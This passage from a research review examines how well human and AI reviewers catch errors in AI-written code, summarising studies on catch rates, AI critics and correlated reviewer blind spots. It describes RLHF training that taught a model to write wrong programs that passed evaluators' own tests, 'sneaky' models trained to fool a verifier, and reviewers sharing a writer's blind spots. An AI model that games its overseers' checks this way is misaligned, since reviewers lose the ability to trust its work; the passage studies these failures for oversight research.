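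Programmers who adopt AI-written code haven't necessarily missed an error in it. If the code is right and the comments helped them understand it, copying it was a good decision. To find out whether comments lower the catch rate, researchers would have to put the same error into code with and without comments. Li and colleagues cite one reason for concern, an experiment by Börstler and Paech in which comments made code seem more readable regardless of the comments' quality.

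Comments can also help people check code. Eye tracking showed that Tang's participants often looked back and forth between the code and its comments, which contained the requests given to Copilot. The researchers think the participants were looking for mismatches. As with Zietsman's docstrings, this check works only if the comment does not repeat the code's mistake.

The person who asked AI for the code may also understand it less well than if they had written it without AI. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers do one programming task with AI and another without. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task. When participants then answered questions about their own code, the median score was 100% for code written without AI and 87.5% for code written with it.

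That is a modest loss, and participants who used AI had usually finished more of the task, so they may have had more code to remember. The experiment tested understanding and included no code review. Still, the person who gives an agent a task is often the first to look at the result, and someone who cannot explain the code is poorly placed to notice what is missing from it.

### Repairing vulnerabilities with AI

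Finding a vulnerability does not help if the repair fails. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on "fake fixes", repairs that pass a program's functional tests but leave the vulnerability in place. Participants will repair vulnerable Python programs from real projects, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an AI assistant. Hidden tests will then try attacks on each repaired program that the participants have not seen.

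The researchers expect more fake fixes when people use AI, but their pilot found fewer. Eight doctoral students submitted 16 repairs written by hand, two of which were fake fixes, and 16 written with GPT-4o mini, none of which were. Seven of the manual repairs and eight of the assisted ones were fully secure. These differences are far too small to support a conclusion. The students did say they trusted the assistant's output with little checking because they knew little about the vulnerabilities.

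Biolo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who manipulated ChatGPT so that it recommended MD5 to 76 participants. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on it. Yet in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, a simple instruction raised detection of the same weakness from 21% to 61%. One possible reason for the difference is that nobody had vouched for MD5 in the code that Braz's participants reviewed. A security instruction may work less well when an insecure choice comes with a model-generated explanation of why it is a good one. The comparison is only suggestive, because writing code with an assistant is a different task from reviewing it.

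### From planted bugs to a model's own errors

The catch rates in these experiments partly reflect the researchers' choice of bugs. Braz and colleagues ran trials beforehand to see how often people found the vulnerabilities, and they took the final rates as a sign that the bugs were neither too easy nor too hard. That makes sense for testing an instruction to reviewers, because an instruction cannot change the catch rate for a bug that everybody or nobody finds. But a model's own errors include bugs of both kinds, and if better models leave behind mostly errors that nobody finds, the catch rate for planted bugs will overestimate the share of those errors that reviewers catch.

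The choice of participants also makes the rates look better than they would be in everyday work. The researchers excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, often by requiring at least one comment, but such people do approve changes in real projects. Even at Microsoft, some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one. The number of bugs may also have raised the rates, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Spadini and colleagues planted more bugs than real code would contain because they would otherwise have needed many more participants.

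Other features of the experiments make the rates look worse. The participants did not know the code, had little at stake and in most cases could only read it. A reviewer who has worked on a program for years may know at once that a number must not be negative, and can run the program to check. On the other hand, the planted bugs in the experiments by Braz and colleagues were all visible within about 160 lines, whereas an error in a real pull request may depend on code in a file the reviewer never opens.

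None of these experiments gave reviewers the natural errors of both a weaker and a stronger model, which is the most important gap for comparing models. Tang and colleagues came closest by using errors that Copilot really made, but they used only one tool and selected the errors. The main experiment by Biolo and colleagues will include GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but participants will choose which of them to use. If the more skilled programmers choose the newer models, their skill will improve the results for those models, regardless of the models' quality.

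## Experiments that change the model and measure the human evaluator

A few experiments change the model and then measure how often people misjudge its work. Most come from scalable oversight, the study of how to check AI output that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The models are long out of date, but the experiments still show how changing a model can change people's judgement.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to code review. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. The experiment therefore tests training that rewards what reviewers approve, one suspected cause of more errors escaping review.

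### Before and after training for approval

Wen and colleagues first trained a small code model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, to imitate correct solutions to difficult programming puzzles from the APPS benchmark. Each puzzle has 34 automated tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The researchers next wanted to train the model for human approval, but they had too few human ratings of such programs for it to learn from. They therefore ran a pilot study of how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest benchmark tests for the puzzle. This reward correlated with human verdicts more strongly (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

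Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training, for 250 puzzles. It went like this:

1. A student saw a puzzle and one program, without knowing which version of the model had written it. No student saw the same puzzle twice.
2. The student had ten minutes to read the program, write tests and run them. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could ask ChatGPT about the code.
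3. The student chose a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that the program was correct. Anything above 50% counted as approval.
4. The student earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, but only $1 for a wrong one given with full confidence.

The trained model was barely more likely to write a correct program, but students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The miss rate, the share of wrong programs that students approved, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The researchers calculated the miss rate only on puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, so a shift toward harder puzzles cannot explain the rise.

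The students tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten students still made more mistakes.

The programs suggest why. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more branches. For one puzzle, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. But the original model's mistake was in a short, separate function where it was easy to find, while the trained model's program had many nested loops and conditions and passed every test its evaluator tried.

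The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. One puzzle asked whether a cinema clerk could give every customer the right change. The original model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, which revealed that the program was wrong. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't have this error and passed all five tests that a student wrote.

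In effect, the training had already applied the students' own checks. Littlewood and colleagues' theorem predicts that a second check of the same kind will do worse on the errors the first one missed. The same prediction applies to a reviewer who writes a few simple tests for code from a model trained on simple tests.

### What this does to escaped errors

The miss rate grew by a factor of 1.6 and the error rate hardly changed, so about 60% more wrong programs got past the students.

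Absolute numbers also require the error rate, p. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) tested the starting model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it solved about 35% of the puzzles, so p is about 0.65.

| Per 100 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 65 | about 65 |
| Miss rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong programs approved | 19 | 31 |

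The other published figures allow a check on this estimate, because two equations must hold:

approved = correct + escaped − wrongly rejected

wrong verdicts = escaped + wrongly rejected

Approvals rose by 14.3 per 100 programs and wrong verdicts by 14.4. If the number of correct programs stayed the same, escapes rose by half the sum of these two increases, or about 14 per 100 programs, close to the 12 in the table. Wrong rejections must then have stayed about the same, so nearly all the extra mistakes were approvals of wrong programs.

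More errors got past people after this change to the model. But Wen and colleagues compared one model before and after one kind of training, not successive generations of models, which usually make fewer errors. If the error rate had halved while the miss rate grew as it did here, about a fifth fewer errors would have got past people. For that number to stay the same, the error rate would have had to fall by 38%, from 65% to 40%. The vulnerable share of Gemini's working programs fell by a third over two years, from 45% to 30%, which would not quite have been enough.

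The size of the effect is also uncertain. With only ten students, the rise in wrong verdicts is barely significant (p = 0.049). A student could reject a wrong program without knowing what was wrong with it, so the initial catch rate of 70% is probably higher than the share of errors the students could have explained to a programmer.

### How much depends on the training

Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward only for programs that passed every test for their puzzle. They evaluated the result on 160 of the 250 puzzles. This time the model did solve more puzzles, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the two easy tests. The students' confidence also matched the truth better. Wrong programs were convincing mostly because the reward differed from real correctness, and a developer can narrow that gap with more thorough tests.

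*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports, however, that training a model only to get the right answer to grade-school maths problems can make its solutions less clear. The researchers then trained "helpful" models to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and "sneaky" models to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful models' solutions more accurately and the sneaky models' solutions less accurately. So a developer who wants code that is easy to review can train a model to write it.

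Chandna and colleagues doubt that Wen's results reveal much about ordinary RLHF. They mainly criticize a second experiment in the same paper, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. With a reward based on general human preferences, the miss rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. But the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the model that assigned rewards was given no story text at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often lack information too.

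When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, cutting the error rate by a factor of 1.8. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so the effect on the miss rate is unknown. In the original experiment, the miss rate grew by a factor of 1.5. Even if the repaired training had increased it by the same factor, evaluators would have accepted fewer wrong answers than before training.

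The programming experiment has milder problems of the same kind. The software cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues inspected this experiment but did not retrain the model. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with human evaluators, either with the same model or with a current one.

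### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to find

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared five OpenAI models of different strengths. Each model summarised one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and people looked for flaws in the summaries. They found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in more than 30% of the strongest models'.

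That could mean that stronger models' work is harder to criticise or that it is better. The researchers had no independent way to tell which summaries were flawed, so they could not use their figures to distinguish between the two explanations.

Saunders and colleagues asked models to critique only summaries in which a person had found a flaw. The same critic model gave a helpful critique less often when a stronger model had written the summary. This comparison leaves out flaws that nobody noticed, which were probably even harder for the critic to point out.

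Stronger models were also better critics, and on this task their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. If that holds for code, a team that upgrades its AI reviewer along with its coding model could see its catch rate rise. Saunders and colleagues warned that they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. Results on their artificial tasks, such as adding long numbers, were less clear.

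They also asked whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. For this they compared three abilities:

- Producing: how good is an average answer from the model?
- Judging: if the model writes two answers and picks the one it considers less likely to be flawed, how good is that one?
- Explaining: if the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person uses the critiques to decide which answer has the less serious flaw, how good is the chosen answer?

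The scores for producing, judging and explaining all measure the quality of an answer, so they can be subtracted from one another. Judging scored higher than producing. For summaries, judging also scored higher than explaining, by about the same amount in weak and strong models. A model could apparently tell that a summary was flawed without being able to show a person why. On two of the four artificial tasks, explaining scored higher than judging, so the gap depends on the task. An AI reviewer that judges better than it explains might give a faulty change a low score but leave no comment that helps anyone fix it.

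More recent work with AI evaluators also found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models of different strengths solved the same problems and other models judged the solutions. To measure how many errors the judges detected, the researchers used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. With stronger solvers, the judges accepted nearly all of the correct solutions but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect. Strong ones might overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer.

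This supports the earlier argument that models stop making easy errors first. But the evaluators were models, and an AI that fails to notice a consistent mistake may differ from a programmer who knows what the program is for. People may well have related difficulties. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions easy for people also tend to be easy for models. If so, models make more of their errors on questions where people are less able to correct them.

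*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which stronger and weaker models argued for an answer that was correct half the time, and a judge decided whether to believe it. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models and became less accurate as a result. Since the share of wrong answers was fixed, only the judges' errors could change. But these models were instructed to defend whichever answer they received, while a coding agent normally tries to write correct code.

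### Giving the evaluator an AI critic

If people find fewer errors as models improve, AI critics might make up some of the loss. In a further experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to find. Other people found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45% when they also saw eight critiques by a model. Reviewing with the critiques took little extra time, and the share of people's criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it).

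McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based forerunner of today's AI reviewers, to point out errors in Python code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. It also asked them to make sure that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

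Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the bugs had been chosen partly for being hard for AI. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their short reviews, then to their lack of specialist knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

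The researchers also used natural bugs, which were errors ChatGPT had made and a person had already noticed. These were typically easier for people to find and less severe than the inserted bugs. Evaluators preferred CriticGPT's reviews of this code to human reviews in 63% of comparisons. Because the test included only bugs that someone had noticed, it provides little evidence about bugs that everyone missed.

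A test on other ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, gives some idea of what people had missed. CriticGPT checked answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap is partly because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

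AI critics also invented more problems than people did. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high". Longer reviews caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms, much as lowering the criterion in signal detection theory raises both hits and false alarms. A person working with CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms, so for this kind of work the person mainly helped by throwing out bad comments.

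The experiment by McAleese and colleagues shows that a team could raise its catch rate considerably by adding an AI critic, even an early one. It cannot show whether better code lowers the catch rate, because they changed the reviewer and kept the kind of code the same. The code was short and came from a chatbot, without the many files of a real project.

Help from an AI does not always make people more accurate, however. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which participants judged GPT-4's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. In the second, people researched the answers online, some with guidance from the model. Neither kind of help improved accuracy overall. In the first study, reading both arguments did help people when the model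 was wrong. In the second, online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together did better than either alone. They concluded that people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. Experienced developers may keep this advantage longer than the participants did, because much of what they know about their own project and its users isn't in any training data.

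### Expert evaluators and annotated errors

To study such questions with harder material, researchers need wrong solutions with a reliable record of what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of this kind, covering medicine, science, mathematics, code and the constructed language Lojban. The code collection has 648 programming problems. About half come with a correct human solution, and the rest come with a solution in which GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug. The researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 missed when it then reviewed the code.

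Human programmers recognised 97.8% of the faulty programs and 99.1% of the correct ones. They had to support each verdict with tests, either one that the program failed or four that it passed. Their catch rate was far above those in the Pac-Man and holiday-program experiments, which shows that bugs an AI overlooks can be easy for a person who tests the code. These experts missed only 2.2% of faulty programs, so their miss rate could in principle grow 45-fold, to about 100%.

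The programmers did much worse at explaining errors in an AI's reasoning. They read GPT-4's arguments about whether each program worked and described what was wrong with them. For flawed arguments, their descriptions matched the reference description 60% of the time. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, they matched only 26% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because experts can reasonably describe the same flaw in different ways. But a correct conclusion also seems to make faulty reasoning easy to overlook, which matters because developers now read many AI-written explanations of code.

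The medical collection contains an accidental test of how experts respond to a model's reputation. Doctors assessed GPT-4's answers to exam questions that the researchers had chosen so that about 80% of the answers were wrong. The doctors did not know this for the first 149 questions. Before the remaining 170, the researchers told them the model did poorly on such questions. One doctor, who assessed every answer, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The other nine doctors, who divided the same questions among themselves, showed no significant change.

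The warning came partway through and was not randomly assigned, so the one doctor's improvement may have had another cause, such as practice. If the warning did cause it, some experts check more carefully when they expect errors and others do not. In that case, a model's good reputation would lower the catch rate more in some teams than in others.

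## How well AI reviewers find known bugs

A new model does not change human reviewers' ability, but a team can use the model to review code as well as write it. Whether more errors escape review then depends partly on whether AI improves faster at writing code or at reviewing it.

Yang and colleagues used CRBugBench to measure how well AI reviewers find bugs. It contains 1,800 real pull requests, each with a bug that a person found. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large repositories at one company.

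In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged, and the author fixed it. In the other half, the bug got past review, and a later pull request repaired it. The researchers traced each of these later-repaired bugs to the earlier pull request that had last touched most of the lines the repair changed or deleted. This method can pick out the wrong change, such as one that only reorganised a faulty line, so the researchers used an AI model to filter out doubtful cases. They then checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

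The reviewing agent gets the project as it stood before the change, along with the change and its title and description. It is not told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most severe first, and a panel of three AI judges decides whether any of the top five describes the known bug.

### Five months of progress

The best agent's catch rate rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July.

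| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Claude Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the bugs that human reviewers had caught | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Caught, of the bugs that human reviewers had missed | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| Caught, overall | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Caught by the first finding alone | 36% | 42% |
| Findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

The overall miss rate fell from 52.3% to 28.1%. If a team relied on the agent alone and the errors in the team's code stayed the same, the upgrade would cut the number of missed errors almost in half. The catch rate rose most for bugs that people had missed.

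But much of the gain came from longer lists of findings. When only the first finding is counted, the catch rate rose by just six points. A longer list helps a team that reads all of it, but CRBugBench does not count false alarms, so it is unclear how many of the extra findings were wrong. When Yang and colleagues asked for more comprehensive reviews, Opus 4.8's catch rate rose by about six points at a similar cost. Opus 5, which already listed more findings, hardly improved.

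A team's miss rate can also grow by a larger factor with a better reviewer, because it starts lower. It could grow by a factor of at most 1.9 if the team relies on Opus 4.6, and 3.6 if it relies on Opus 5.

Every agent reviewed the same bugs, in changes dating from 2015 to 2026, and the benchmark does not separate AI-written code from human code. It therefore shows that AI reviewers are improving on a fixed set of errors, but not whether they keep up as the errors change. Newer models may also have seen more of the open-source repairs in training, but catch rates rose on the company's code too, which cannot have been in their training data.

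### Where AI reviewers fail

On the company's code, the same agents caught up to 25.5 percentage points fewer bugs. About a fifth of this gap is because only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the diff, the list of changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs. To find bugs that aren't visible there, a reviewer has to read other files, run the program or know something about the project. The company's repositories are also larger, with over 100,000 source files on average, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source ones.

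Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature on the open-source tasks while holding the others constant. An agent with a 50% chance of catching a bug that isn't visible in the diff would have about a 72% chance of catching a similar bug that is visible. An agent with a 50% chance of catching a bug in a change of average size would have only about a 37% chance in a change one standard deviation larger. If better models lead people to submit larger changes, AI reviewers will miss more bugs, as human reviewers would.

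Across the leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in 8% of their steps. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than the OpenAI models, which helped it find a few bugs that they missed.

Some agents trusted the author too much. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both explained what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model approved it. The agents apparently took the clear description as evidence that the code was right, although it should have made the mismatch easier to notice.

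An upgrade can also make an AI reviewer worse at finding some bugs. In one comparison between models, in 8.9% of tasks the newer model missed bugs that the older one had caught. For Opus 5, the figure was at most 1.2%.

### Why the human figure is 50%

Yang and colleagues report catch rates of 50% for human reviewers and 71.9% for the best agent, and a combined rate of 82.1%. The benchmark's design fixed the human rate at 50%, however good the reviewers were, because the researchers chose 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed. With three caught bugs for every missed one, the human rate would have been 75%.

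The combined figure depends on the same choice, because it adds the 50% of bugs that people caught to 64.2% of the rest. If human reviewers really caught 30%, about as many as in the Pac-Man experiment, the combined rate would be 75%. Yang and colleagues report that their search found similar numbers of both kinds of bug, but they limited how many candidates they took from each project, so this is weak evidence about what people catch. The benchmark also omits bugs that nobody ever found, and including them would probably lower every figure.

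### Other benchmarks

Catch rates vary greatly between tests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that was later fixed. The best systems caught about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1%, although AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged this reviewer by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate its ability to find bugs.

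The lower rates are partly due to older models and partly to the kind of bug. GPT-5 mini, a small model tested on both benchmarks, caught at best 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2. In CRBugBench, it caught 33.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 54.7% of those they had caught. The similarity of the first two figures may be a coincidence, since the model was run differently in each test, but it suggests that a benchmark's score depends heavily on whether it includes bugs that people find easy to catch.

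A reviewer told what to look for can do far better. In *BUGSCOPE*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model study one example of each type of bug and write instructions for finding more. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their system found 29 of 33 real bugs, and 86% of its reports were correct. On a score that combines these two measures, it got 0.87, while Claude Code with the much newer Opus 4.6 got 0.51. But in ordinary review nobody tells the reviewer which type of bug to expect, and a new model may introduce types for which there are no examples yet.

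*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examined code that AI had written for real developers, using 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# from their conversations with GPT models. The researchers ran several scanners, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. In October 2024, GPT-4o detected and repaired about half of them. In September 2025, detection and repair rates were around 75% to 80%. GPT-4.1 detected 46 vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.1 45 and GPT-5 44, and each model repaired nearly all of those it detected.

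This is further evidence that AI reviewers are getting better at finding a fixed set of errors. A scanner had already flagged all 56 vulnerabilities, so the study leaves out those that scanners miss, which may be harder for models too. The models also raised false alarms. For example, they reported several types of vulnerability in a file containing a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log.

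### When the writing model improves as well

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, come closest to testing this report's question with AI reviewers. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 competition puzzles, then had each model review both sets. The reviewer could not run any code and had to return either the original draft or a corrected version. Hidden tests determined whether the returned program was correct.

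On these puzzles, Claude was the stronger writer, with 10 wrong drafts compared with GPT-5.5's 33.

| Reviewer | Writer | Wrong drafts | Repaired | Still wrong | Correct drafts broken | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 10 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 20 |

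With Claude as the reviewer, the stronger writer made 70% fewer errors than the weaker one, but the share of errors that survived review rose from 21% to 70%. Seven errors got through in both cases, so the lower catch rate cancelled out the whole improvement. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the code, fewer of the stronger writer's errors survived (7 instead of 12), but the reviewer also broke 13 correct programs, so slightly more programs ended up wrong with the stronger writer than with the weaker one.

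Claude produced only ten wrong drafts, so one more repair would noticeably change the results. The two writers are also models from different companies, not successive versions of one model. At least one of GPT-5.5's failures was a formatting mistake that stopped the test program from reading its answer, which a team would notice before any review. And because the reviewer had to submit a program every time, it may have rewritten code it would otherwise have left alone. Still, both reviewers did much worse on the stronger writer's errors, which fits the argument that better models leave harder errors behind.

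*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance of OpenAI's review agent on human and AI-written code. The agent reviews every pull request within the company and many outside it. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

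Those percentages measure how useful the reviewer's comments are, and are little help in estimating how many bugs it misses. To measure that, OpenAI tested the reviewer on known problems in the company's own code. The reviewer found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and it did worse on Codex's code as the computation available to it decreased. Codex's errors may be harder to find, or the reviewer may share the writer's weaknesses, since both use the same underlying model.

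An earlier AI reviewer had raised each of the known problems and a person had confirmed them, so they do not include errors that AI reviewers always miss. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code. However, they did not compare code from older and newer models, so their results do not show whether the gap between human and AI-written code is growing.

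They also accepted a slightly lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Better code will make that trade-off harder, because when errors are rare, a reviewer has to comment less often to keep false alarms down, and so misses a larger share of the errors.

### What people do with AI comments

AI comments do not always help a human reviewer find serious bugs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted problems in the programs, from duplicated code to logic bugs. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4.

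The developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. Its help increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones, and it saved them no time. They mostly looked at the places GPT-4 had pointed out, whereas developers without its help commented on a much wider variety of places.

In a third version of the experiment, the researchers gave the developers a review that named every planted problem and told them an AI had written it. The developers still took as long as those working alone, because they had to understand and check each comment.

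In the 2024 CriticGPT experiment, by contrast, AI critiques did help people catch more bugs. The difference may be that OpenAI had trained CriticGPT specifically to find bugs, while Tufano and colleagues gave an ordinary chatbot a one-sentence request for a detailed review. If people mainly check what the AI points out, they will find additional serious bugs only when the AI has found them first.

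That also casts doubt on CRBugBench's combined catch rate of 82.1%. The human reviewers worked without the agent's comments. If they had seen the comments first, they might have looked less carefully elsewhere and missed some of the bugs they found on their own. A team could avoid this by having people write their own comments before reading the AI's.

A human reader can also catch a bug that the AI reports but does not act on. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong code changes. At high effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 of the wrong changes but identified the defect in its review in 16 of those cases, possibly because it treated the correct behaviour as something the task did not require. A person who read the reviews could have stopped those 16 changes, which would go through on a team that merges whatever the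 AI accepts.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to relying on AI reviewers is that they may share the knowledge gaps of the model that wrote the code. Many companies already let agents review their own code.

Suppose code contains 100 errors and two reviewers each miss 40 of them. The number of errors that both miss depends on how often the second reviewer misses the ones the first missed.

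| | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors that escape both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 40% | 16 |
| Correlated misses | 70% | 28 |
| Identical misses | 100% | 40 |

The reviewers are equally good in all three cases, and only the overlap in the errors they miss differs. A growing overlap can therefore cancel out an improvement in the reviewers. If each reviewer improves and misses only 30 errors, but the second misses 93% of the errors the first missed, 28 errors still go uncaught, as many as in the middle row.

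*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports how many known errors two AI reviewers both missed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and added 150 errors to them in separate sessions. In a fresh session, Claude found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. These included 35 errors that both models found, so both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54.

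Of the 94 errors that Claude missed in its first review, a second Claude review found 8 and a GPT-5.4 review found 29. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Only a third of the material was code, and a program determined which errors each review had found, with nobody checking its results by hand.

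Human and AI reviewers also overlap in the bugs they miss. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of the bugs they had missed. Some of that difference may be due to bugs that the researchers traced to the wrong pull request, where no reviewer could have found them. The rest suggests that some bugs are hard for both people and AI reviewers to catch.

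The overlap between models may also grow as they improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice tests. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

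For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they instead match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. When models judged each other's answers, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct.

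This is a good reason to worry about AI reviewers, but the evidence is indirect. The models are old, and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Errors in the answer keys could also produce part of the trend, because the best models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with errors in code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers from different companies miss the same bugs. Four reviewers each checked five functions that broke rules from specialised fields, five times per function. Claude and OpenAI's Codex caught the same three bugs every time and never caught the other two, so using both would have caught no more of these bugs than using one. Gemini also caught one of those two, an error in aircraft fuel reserves. None of the four ever caught the other, which broke a rule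 about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis.

Zietsman chose these rules because they were obscure, so the results do not show how often such errors occur. They show that a second company's model can fill some gaps but not others. A model can also catch its own errors, as in *Broken by Default*, where models recognised most of the vulnerabilities they had written.

A low catch rate can also reflect a reviewer's reluctance to block programs rather than an inability to see their bugs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had AI reviewers check short programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed their visible tests. Hidden tests showed that 110 were wrong. An OpenAI model that read each program eight times blocked 30% of the wrong programs at least once, along with 16% of the correct ones. A stronger model from Anthropic, which also made Claude Haiku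 4.5, blocked only about 4% of the wrong programs and 3% of the correct ones.

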